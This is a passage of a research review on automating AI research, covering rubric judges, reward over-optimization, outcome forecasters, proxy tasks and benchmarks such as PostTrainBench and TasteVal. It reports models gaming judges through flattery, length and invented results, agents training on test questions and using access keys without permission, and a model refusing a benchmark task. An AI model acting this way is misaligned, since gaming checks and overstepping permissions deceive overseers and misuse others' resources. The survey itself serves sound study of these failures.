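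The average score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 33.7 to 38.6 over five benchmarks after it was trained to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, and then trained with GRPO. GRPO alone raised the average to 35.9. All of these results depend on model judges, and no humans evaluated the plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria, measured the leakage and scored the benchmarks, so its biases could affect all three.

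### Training against an automated reviewer

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) grades whole papers with a reviewer model trained on 4,189 conference submissions and their human reviews. For each new paper, the model simulates several reviewers and averages their scores on a 10-point scale. Its accept-or-reject decisions were right 74% of the time on held-out submissions, about as often as an individual human reviewer's (75%). Its average error in predicting scores was 0.92, which is 21% lower than a human reviewer's 1.16, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 27%.

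A second model learned to write papers by training on published ones. It wrote three papers from a list of references, and the ones the reviewer scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for further training. To save time, Weng and colleagues had the model make up the experimental results. Even a perfect judge of the text couldn't have determined whether the methods worked, and the model could raise its score by making up better results.

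Preference training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. For comparison, the reviewer model gave human preprints an average of 5.24 and accepted conference papers 5.69. Selection had a larger effect than training. When the researchers generated 100 papers and kept the one the reviewer model rated highest, its average score was 7.02.

Three human experts then read papers that had gone through this selection and gave them an average score of 4.8, below the 5.5 average for real submissions to the same conference. The reviewer model had ranked the selected papers above accepted work. The experts didn't score any unselected papers from this model, so it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point difference between 7.02 and 4.8 came from selection. The reviewer's good accuracy on human submissions is weak evidence of its accuracy on this model's papers, because human submissions don't normally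 consist of invented results.

### Over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization usually requires many human judgements, because the training score alone can't show whether quality is still improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimized a language model against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

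The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score is back where it started at a distance about 2.7 times as great. In practice, though, developers can't locate the peak without some equivalent of the gold model.

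Gao and colleagues also saw the effect when they simply picked the highest-scoring of many outputs, as Weng and colleagues did with their 100 papers. Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied over-optimization with rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts were wrong acceptances and 6.8% were wrong rejections, according to the panel's majority vote. For the stronger judge, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. These are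 shares of all verdicts, not the false positive and false negative rates defined earlier.

When the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied, the researchers checked whether the whole panel rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, so most of the apparent progress in the late stages was false. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

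Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or addressed only a related topic, and they inferred claims that an answer never made. For example, a judge might accept a research plan that tunes only the new method when the criterion requires tuning both methods. Since the two models share these weaknesses, a second judge may not catch everything the first one misses.

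Even correct grading didn't solve the problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but without them it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

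This differs from Goel and colleagues' result, where experts who were not limited to the rubric preferred the trained model. Goel and colleagues' word limit and early stopping may have helped, but the tasks and evaluators also differed. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their panel may itself make mistakes.

### Detecting over-optimization

One way to detect over-optimization is to compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's throughout training, as Goel and colleagues did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its scores by a constant, so a growing gap between the scores is a better warning than a large one. But if the model learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, both scores rise and the gap stays small.

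In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with judges that reason before giving a verdict produced better models than training with judges that don't. But with enough training, the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. According to *Checking the Checkers*, outputs from this kind of training won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

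Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are with and without it. As training succeeds, the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, and the gap shrinks. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal could help developers who have no stronger model. However, its standard is answers that follow the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric omits something important.

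Developers can also look for specific tricks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as typical ways to exploit a judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and an auditing agent that had no information about the biases detected all six cases. Shao and colleagues add new criteria during training to penalise tricks as they appear, such as copying source text word for word to improve citation accuracy.

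### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A judge that agreed perfectly with experts could still choose bad research ideas if the experts can't tell which ideas will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts had rated ideas by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet more highly than ideas by human researchers.

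The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent, and the researchers didn't know which. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, spending an average of 103 hours on the project. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

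| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas lost 1.98 points on the overall score, and human ideas lost 0.63. Reviewers may be stricter with finished projects, but that should lower both groups' scores, and AI ideas still lost 1.35 points more. Their scores also fell significantly more on the other three measures. Human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that AI ideas lost their apparent advantage, but it does not show that they were worse than human ideas.

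Changes to the projects explain little of the drop. The agent had often proposed evaluations by native speakers or other experts, which would have taken too much time and money. In six projects, the researchers replaced human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusions. More importantly, the results gave the reviewers new information. Many had assumed from the proposals alone that the method would work, but now they could see weak performance, missing baselines and high computing costs.

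For a training loop, the correlation between scores before and after execution matters more than the averages. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative. Noisy reviews would weaken any correlation, and 24 AI ideas are a small sample. But there is little reason here to think that keeping the experts' favorite ideas would select the ones that work. A model trained to predict the experts' opinions would have the same problem.

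The ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, so the gap may be smaller for newer models or other kinds of research. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study also had an easier task, since they compared two plans for the same goal, and a published paper had already shown that goal to be worth pursuing. Testing whether the experts' preference predicts better research would require carrying out both plans for a sample of goals and comparing the results.

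## Predicting a result instead of running the experiment

A forecaster predicts how an experiment would turn out, for example which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. It can be the same kind of language model as a judge of plausibility and read the same proposals, but an experiment can prove its predictions wrong. Developers can therefore measure its error rates and train it on real outcomes. A judge is trained on opinions, and even expert opinions predicted the results poorly when researchers carried out the human and AI ideas described earlier.

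### Learning from published comparisons

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a forecaster from conference papers. Each example has a research goal, two competing ideas and a label for the winner. The results for both ideas come from the same paper, because results in different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas, such as data preparation. The winner is the idea that did better on most benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

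A model that had already read a paper could recall which idea had performed better instead of predicting it. Each of the 1,585 test pairs therefore includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the model being trained. The system also searched for related work, but only among papers from before that date. A language model wrote the descriptions of the ideas, with instructions to leave out any results, and student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers.

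After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner with the two ideas in either order. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so the model had some skill before fine-tuning.

The comparison with human experts used 45 test pairs on language-model topics, and five experts voted on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the experts' accuracy to 60%. The experts spent an average of nine minutes per prediction, presumably much less than they would spend before committing months to a project. The result shows that such predictions are hard for people, but a lead of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is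 better.

The most relevant figure for a research loop is the system's 63.6% accuracy in a separate test on unpublished ideas. The test used 35 of the human and AI prompting methods mentioned above, which researchers had carried out. Wen and colleagues paired each method with its baseline and had 33 pairs left after removing ties. The system was right on 21. A forecaster with consistent answers and no skill would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The share of ideas that beat their baselines also matters, because always predicting failure would have earned the same score if 64% of the ideas had failed.

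### Reinforcement learning on leaderboard results

Outcomes can also serve as rewards for training the forecaster. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank them by benchmark score. They trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then name the winner. The reward was 3 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 for the format.

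This model scored 71.35% under the same rule about swapping the ideas, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. Plain fine-tuning on the winners' labels scored higher than both, at 77.1%. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, where two versions trained this way scored 48% and 49%, compared with 46% for both plain fine-tuning and GPT-5.

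The written reasoning was often worthless. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another justified its choices by saying an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Reasoning stayed coherent only in versions that first learned from example arguments and then trained with one particular algorithm. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so it did not favour sound arguments.

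Mule and colleagues controlled for leakage less strictly than the conference-paper study did. No idea appeared in both their training and test sets, but the two sets covered the same years, so Qwen3's earlier training data may have described some of the test results. Their best model scored 67.5% on the test pairs from the conference papers.

### Predicting scores and training curves

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how much a change will affect a program's score, rather than only which of two ideas is better. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight past machine learning competitions. Five models then saw the code, its current score and each change, and predicted the new score.

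The predictions of the best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shared about half of their variation with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas, but it typically predicted a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations when the actual gain was 2. For half of the ideas, the researchers had asked for a change that would worsen the score. Direction may be harder to predict in a real search, where a research agent tries to propose only improvements.

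A model that overrated its own ideas would be a poor filter for them. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This is good evidence against self-preference, but the test can't detect an error that all five models share. Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea only once, so even a perfect forecaster would probably have had an R² below 1.

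A forecaster can also wait until an experiment has begun. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first 20% of 682 training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of each curve. They measured skill as the reduction in error compared with assuming that the last observed value would stay the same. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and a curve-fitting method that didn't use the settings or code scored 0.62. On noisy reinforcement learning rewards, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

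A description of the experiment improved predictions most when the early training curve gave no clue to the result. Half of the 72 small models were trained with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. Given a description of that change, two language models correctly predicted which run would finish better in all 36 pairs.

### What a 63.6% filter is worth

The test on unpublished ideas resembles a filter, because each prediction said whether a new idea would beat its baseline. Suppose the errors are symmetric, so the forecaster accepts 63.6% of good ideas and 36.4% of bad ones. By the odds rule, one pass multiplies the odds that an idea is good by

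$$\frac{0.636}{0.364}\approx 1.75$$

If 5% of 1,000 ideas are good, the filter passes 378 ideas, of which 32 are good. The share of good ideas rises from 5% to 8.4%, which is still far too low for training data, but finding a good idea now takes about 12 experiments instead of 20. The filter also loses 18 of the 50 good ideas, which is a sensible trade when generating ideas takes much less effort than running experiments.

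The factor depends heavily on the assumption of symmetry. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad ideas, a lenient forecaster that accepted 90% of the good ideas and 62.8% of the bad ones would also have an accuracy of 63.6%, but it would multiply the odds by only 1.4. A strict forecaster that accepted 40% of the good ideas and 12.8% of the bad ones would have the same accuracy but multiply the odds by 3.1.

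Reading the same description again gives a forecaster no new evidence, so the factor of 1.75 does not apply again on every pass. If it did, five passes would multiply the odds by 16, as much as the single experiment in the earlier example. If the forecaster always gives the same answer, a second pass accepts everything that survived the first, so its factor is one. If the answers vary, repetition removes only the random part of the forecaster's errors.

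*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a forecaster's accuracy is limited by the information it is given. Suppose that many proposals share the same description, and that the new method wins in 70% of them because of details the description omits. A forecaster that sees only the description can be right at most 70% of the time on average, however large it is and however long it reasons. More reasoning can bring a poor forecaster closer to this limit, but only new evidence, such as a short training run, can raise it.

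Combining several forecasters also adds little accuracy. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), by Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta, three leading models from different companies were right on 65% to 67% of pairs of candidate programs. A majority vote of the three was right on 68%, compared with the roughly 73% expected if their errors had been independent. Letting an agent run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing raised accuracy to 78.5%, and allowing four hours raised it to 84%.

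### Forecasts as cheap rewards

Forecasts could save the most computation in reinforcement learning. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* estimates that training a model to propose improvements would require about 25,600 scored proposals. Testing all of them on a 486-million-parameter model would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

Published papers are an imperfect source of training data for such a reward because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed outright. In the conference-paper pairs, even the losing idea was often a baseline from an earlier publication. A forecaster trained on these pairs has mostly learned to compare published methods, but most ideas in a research loop would never have been publishable. Logs of automated experiments avoid this problem because they include the failures.

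Results are harder to predict for unfamiliar ideas, even with such logs. Lee and colleagues trained a selector called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs that agents had written and run. It was right on 79.4% of new pairs but only 71.5% of pairs in which it had seen neither program. Every test pair came from one of the 26 tasks in its training data, so a truly new research direction would be further from anything it had learned.

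Training a generator against a forecaster also reinforces outputs that exploit the forecaster's mistakes, which leads to over-optimization, as it does with judges. Wen and colleagues tested their system for 289 possible biases. Its accuracy averaged 81% when the suspected feature belonged to the better idea and 68.5% when it belonged to the worse one. The system was slightly biased toward complex or specialised ideas, which a generator could learn to exploit.

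*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* tested this danger. Its forecaster is a fixed language model that reads records of real experiments and predicts the gain from each new proposal. When the records stayed the same throughout training, the forecaster's ranking of the generator's proposals eventually became worse than random. When the researchers periodically ran the proposals the forecaster rated highest and added the results to its records, the ranking remained largely sound. On unseen tasks with ordinary language models, the trained generator's proposals improved the target model on average, while the untrained generator's made it worse.

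*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar et al., 2026) compares three kinds of reward for agents that enter machine learning competitions. The score is the agent's average leaderboard percentile on tasks not used in training.

| Reward for the 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 |
| Real experiments only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
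| Forecasts only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Forecasts, with about 10% of groups run for real | 349 | 21.6 |

Forecasts alone produced most of the improvement at less than a third of the cost. Yang and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that biased forecasts can keep the score below the best achievable, however long training lasts. Their mixed method uses the real results to correct the forecasts and gives the real results more weight. Simply mixing the two kinds of reward, without the corrections, reached only 16.8.

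The correction changes the size of the predicted scores but keeps their order. If the forecaster rated a bad solution above a good one, the correction can make them tie but can't reverse them. A blind spot in the forecaster could therefore still affect the forecast groups, and only the real experiments could counteract it.

### Letting experiments decide among the finalists

Using forecasts only to decide which experiments to run is safer, because a wrong forecast may waste an experiment or lose an idea but is never treated as a result. Foster and colleagues had a research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step, used a forecaster to choose one, and ran only that one. On 20 tasks, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it normally reached in 24. Its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the forecaster also used pilot experiments, on a scale where 1 is the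 published record. Always running all 15 programs and keeping the best would have reached 0.748. The gains are uncertain. A randomly chosen run with either kind of forecaster beat a run without one about 59% of the time, with a 95% interval that started just above 50%.

ForeCritic saved more by replacing experiments throughout the search. In two of the three agents that Lee and colleagues tested, only the final program had to run. Across all three, average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of the originals. Accuracy mattered. A faster selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents.

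Forecasts can also save computation after a run has started. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, stopping every run at 20% and continuing only the one that a language model expected to finish best. The chosen runs' final losses came within 1% of the best, as a share of the range in each group, and the method used about two-thirds less computation than finishing every run. Choosing the runs that were leading at that point worked as well only if a quarter to a half of the runs were continued. On groups of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, however, the forecasts did no better than choosing the leading runs.

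Running only the ideas the forecaster favours catches its false positives but not its false negatives, because nobody tests the rejected ideas. Developers can estimate how many good ideas they are missing by also running a small random sample of the rejected ones. At the rates above, about 3% of the rejected ideas would be good, so a sample of 100 would contain about three good ones.

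## Building research tasks that can be scored automatically

Forecasts can reduce the number of experiments needed only when a problem has already been set up with a program to change and a score to predict. Research questions rarely come in that form. A proxy task is an automatically scored task that stands in for open-ended research, and its designers must decide which parts of the original question to leave out.

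### Turning "find a better optimizer" into a task

Designers of an optimizer task would first fix the model and the data, for example a language model with 100 million parameters and two billion tokens of web text. The agent may rewrite only the optimizer, since it could otherwise raise its score by improving the architecture. But the score then measures how well an optimizer suits this particular setup, and one that works best with a different initialization or larger batches will look worse than it is.

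The designers then set a training budget. If every run gets the same number of updates, an optimizer that takes twice as long per update isn't penalized. If every run gets one hour on a certain GPU, slow updates hurt an optimizer's score, but so does code that runs poorly on that GPU. Either way, an optimizer whose advantage appears only in longer training will lose. Memory use doesn't count unless the designers limit it.

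Task designers also need a tuned baseline. They might try 50 combinations of settings for AdamW, repeat the best one with several seeds, and score the agent by how far its loss falls below the average of those repeated runs. The score then measures improvement over AdamW after 50 trials. An agent that tries 500 settings for its own optimizer has an unfair advantage, but a strict limit on trials favours optimizers that are easy to tune over those that perform best when tuned well.

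A hidden test set stops the agent from picking a program that memorised the validation text or was lucky on it. Adding one changes the original question very little. But the hidden text usually comes from the same source as the rest, so the score doesn't show whether the optimizer works on computer code, or whether a lower loss makes the model more useful.

Testing the best candidates again on a larger model reveals some effects that don't appear in the small model. But a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes about 100 times the computation, so only a few candidates would get this test. A training loop would therefore learn almost entirely from results on the small model. Even the larger model, at a billion parameters, would be far smaller than the leading commercial models.

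The finished task can measure progress, but it no longer lets the agent conclude that the optimizer was the wrong thing to work on. A researcher might find after a week that better data would help more.

### Competitions, speed records and replications

The table shows an example of each main kind of proxy task. It draws on a list in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and on Replica, the figure-replication tasks built by Falck and colleagues. *PostTrainBench* (2026) is about post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant.

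| Task | What the agent does | What determines the score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle | Each competition's metric, compared with human entries | Testing, though developers also train on similar competitions |
| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | A program's score, compared with experts under time limits | Testing |
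| NanoGPT speedrun | Makes a small language model train faster | Training time and model quality | Testing, with similar tasks used for training |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains small models | Results on seven benchmarks | Testing |
| Replica | Reproduces a missing figure from a paper | A judge with a rubric | 242 tasks for training, 68 for testing |

Kaggle competitions are convenient because they come with data, a metric and thousands of human entries. The organisers have also done much of the research already by framing the problem. On such competitions, the AIRA2 agents described earlier reached an average percentile rank of 76.

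A speed record is easier to interpret than a competition score but covers much less. The best program from the nanoGPT search described earlier took about nine times as long as the human record. Kirgis and colleagues list another 2026 experiment, in which the company Prime Intellect reports that agents beat the human baseline.

PostTrainBench gives an agent more freedom. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the agent gets a small base model, a single H100 GPU and ten hours, with no starter code, prescribed strategy or human help. It has to improve the model on one of seven benchmarks. With four base models, a full evaluation covers 28 combinations. If the agent makes the model worse, it gets the untrained model's score.

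The untrained models average 7.5, and the official versions, which their developers post-trained, average 51.1. The best agent scored 23.2 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 33.8 on a revised version of the benchmark. That score is 60% of the way from the untrained models' average to that of the official versions. In the paper's own tests, which used a weaker GPU and gave the agents extra instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4.

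The comparison with official models favors the agents, because an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark while a company's model has to handle many kinds of tasks. On BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, one agent's model scored 89%, higher than the official version.

Agents have also found shortcuts. In the original tests, some trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or generated data with access keys they had no permission to use. A subtler shortcut, which the rules allow, is to run a larger model on the GPU and train the small one to imitate it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Gao and colleagues warn that this strategy may raise scores, so part of a gap between two agents can come from a choice that is weak evidence of research ability.

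### Generating tasks in bulk

People built most of these tasks by hand, which is too slow for a training loop that needs thousands of problems. Gao and colleagues automated the work with a system called RSI-Craft. It searched an existing collection of evaluations and three years of papers from seven conferences for datasets that could serve as post-training targets. An agent checked each candidate and kept 547. The system then found the data, reproduced the scoring code and discarded whatever didn't run, leaving 315 tasks.

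Two more filters reduced these to 281. One removes tasks with unreliable scores, such as those where a judge gives very different verdicts on repeated readings. The other compares a small untrained model with the much stronger GPT-5-mini, and keeps a task only if their scores differ by at least 10 percentage points and are not both above 80% or both below 20%. This removes tasks that don't distinguish good models from poor ones, but also the hardest problems, where even the stronger model mostly fails.

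To save time, the system keeps at most 300 examples per task. At an accuracy of 50%, a score on 300 examples has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so an apparent gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

The researchers had leading models attempt the tasks and saved 324 of the sessions as training data. They filtered out bad habits, such as changing settings repeatedly without looking at any errors, and sessions that didn't improve the target score. They then trained two smaller models to imitate what remained. On PostTrainBench, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.7 to 16.5 and the 35-billion-parameter model's from 13.1 to 29.9.

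Some of this improvement came from completing runs more reliably. Before training, the larger model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 combinations, and afterwards it did so in all 28. It also chose better experiments, since the share of its runs that improved on earlier results rose from 25% to 35%. For the smaller model that share fell from 15% to 12%, so its higher score came from completing many more runs.

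Both filters seem to matter. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the larger model scored 53.3 after training on sessions that passed both, 30.7 with only the filter for bad habits and 26.1 with only the filter for results. The shorter version has only 12 combinations, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. A plausible reason for them is that a session can improve the score despite bad habits, and a model that imitates it learns the habits too.

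The loop also had trouble with hard problems, much as theorem provers do. The 281 tasks in RSI-Dojo include many difficult mathematical ones, but attempts at them rarely produced a measurable gain, so the filter removed them. The trained model remained weak on AIME, a mathematics competition. Gao and colleagues note that the loop is not yet closed, because the training sessions came from other models and the trained model has not trained a successor.

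Replica also builds its tasks automatically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the results figures in 100 well-known papers and blacks them out, and people then inspect every task. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric without seeing the figure, so that the rubric covers the paper's claims and not details of the plot. The judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, has ten minutes to examine the code and can rerun it.

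Falck and colleagues used these tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a GPT-5.5 coding agent. The training tasks all came from machine learning papers, while the test tasks came from papers that apply AI to science. The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. Its average lead was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. The same kind of judge supplied the training reward. Human experts also preferred Faraday, but they compared only attempts where the judge had already scored it higher, so their preference doesn't show how often Faraday is better overall.

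### TasteVal

An agent can fail at any of these tasks because it writes poor code or because it chooses poor experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the choice of experiments separately in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem and measures the other two abilities.

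It has eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, pretraining language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn set six criteria for every task:

- No solution exists online, and copying the solution to a similar problem doesn't earn a high score.
- The best achievable score is far above what experts reach.
- The task resembles work at the leading AI laboratories.
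- The score is continuous, not just a pass or a fail.
- An expert can do far better than a naive solution within 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU.
- Together, the tasks cover a wide range of AI research.

The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Two other models monitor the messages in each direction. The Researcher sees only the validation score, never the test score. A run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours in total.

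To check that this division doesn't handicap the models, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs in one session, and it did about equally well.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and budgets. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading the literature first and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

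The main result is the compute multiplier, which is the expert's computation divided by the model's at the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the results into multipliers relative to the expert, so the figure is partly indirect.

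They estimate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models therefore reach a given result much faster, but the best result they can reach with the full budget has improved more slowly.

Models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied when an experiment was repeated, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This probably does little harm on TasteVal's low-noise tasks, but on a noisier problem the model could end up building on a series of lucky results.

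A model classified 540 of the submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined published methods essentially unchanged. It's therefore unclear whether the models can't invent new components or the tasks don't require them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones from the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each and found that random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models' average error is halfway between these two figures.

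The paper's main caveat is that the tasks were deliberately chosen to be easy to verify. Scoring has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes, and one GPU is enough. To test how much the clear score helps, it was removed from four tasks, so the model had no validation data and knew only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

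TasteVal would be an expensive source of training rewards. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, about one-thirtieth the cost of an expert's run, but a GRPO group of eight would still cost over $2,000 and use up to 320 GPU-hours. Each task also took about 30 hours to design and build, so making 10,000 of them would take roughly 150 person-years. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so TasteVal serves only as a test.

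### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has applied proxy tasks to its research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that train small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, such as deceiving or flattering people. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on one failure at a time. They read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and share the result with the others. This continues for up to 48 hours. Claude's parameters do not change, so the system is a search rather than a training loop.

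The score covers three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap to a perfect score the new method has closed:

$$\text{closed}_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single benchmark with no improvement reduces the score to zero. This discourages methods that exploit one benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

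A method also has to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check for this is weak. A method fails only if the 95% interval for the trained model lies entirely below the interval for the untrained one. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a model can lose roughly 11 points and still pass. A smaller test would be even easier to pass because its intervals would be wider. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

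Chen and colleagues also checked the results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, with an automated audit called Petri that invents new scenarios, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For all ten failures, the leading methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark, and the selected methods mostly held up in the other two tests. These results are stronger evidence of a real change in behaviour than the original scores, although Petri also relies on a model as its judge.

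The comparison with people is less informative. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception while experienced researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over their proposals. Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed, while Claude's best method was selected from about 150 that were tested.

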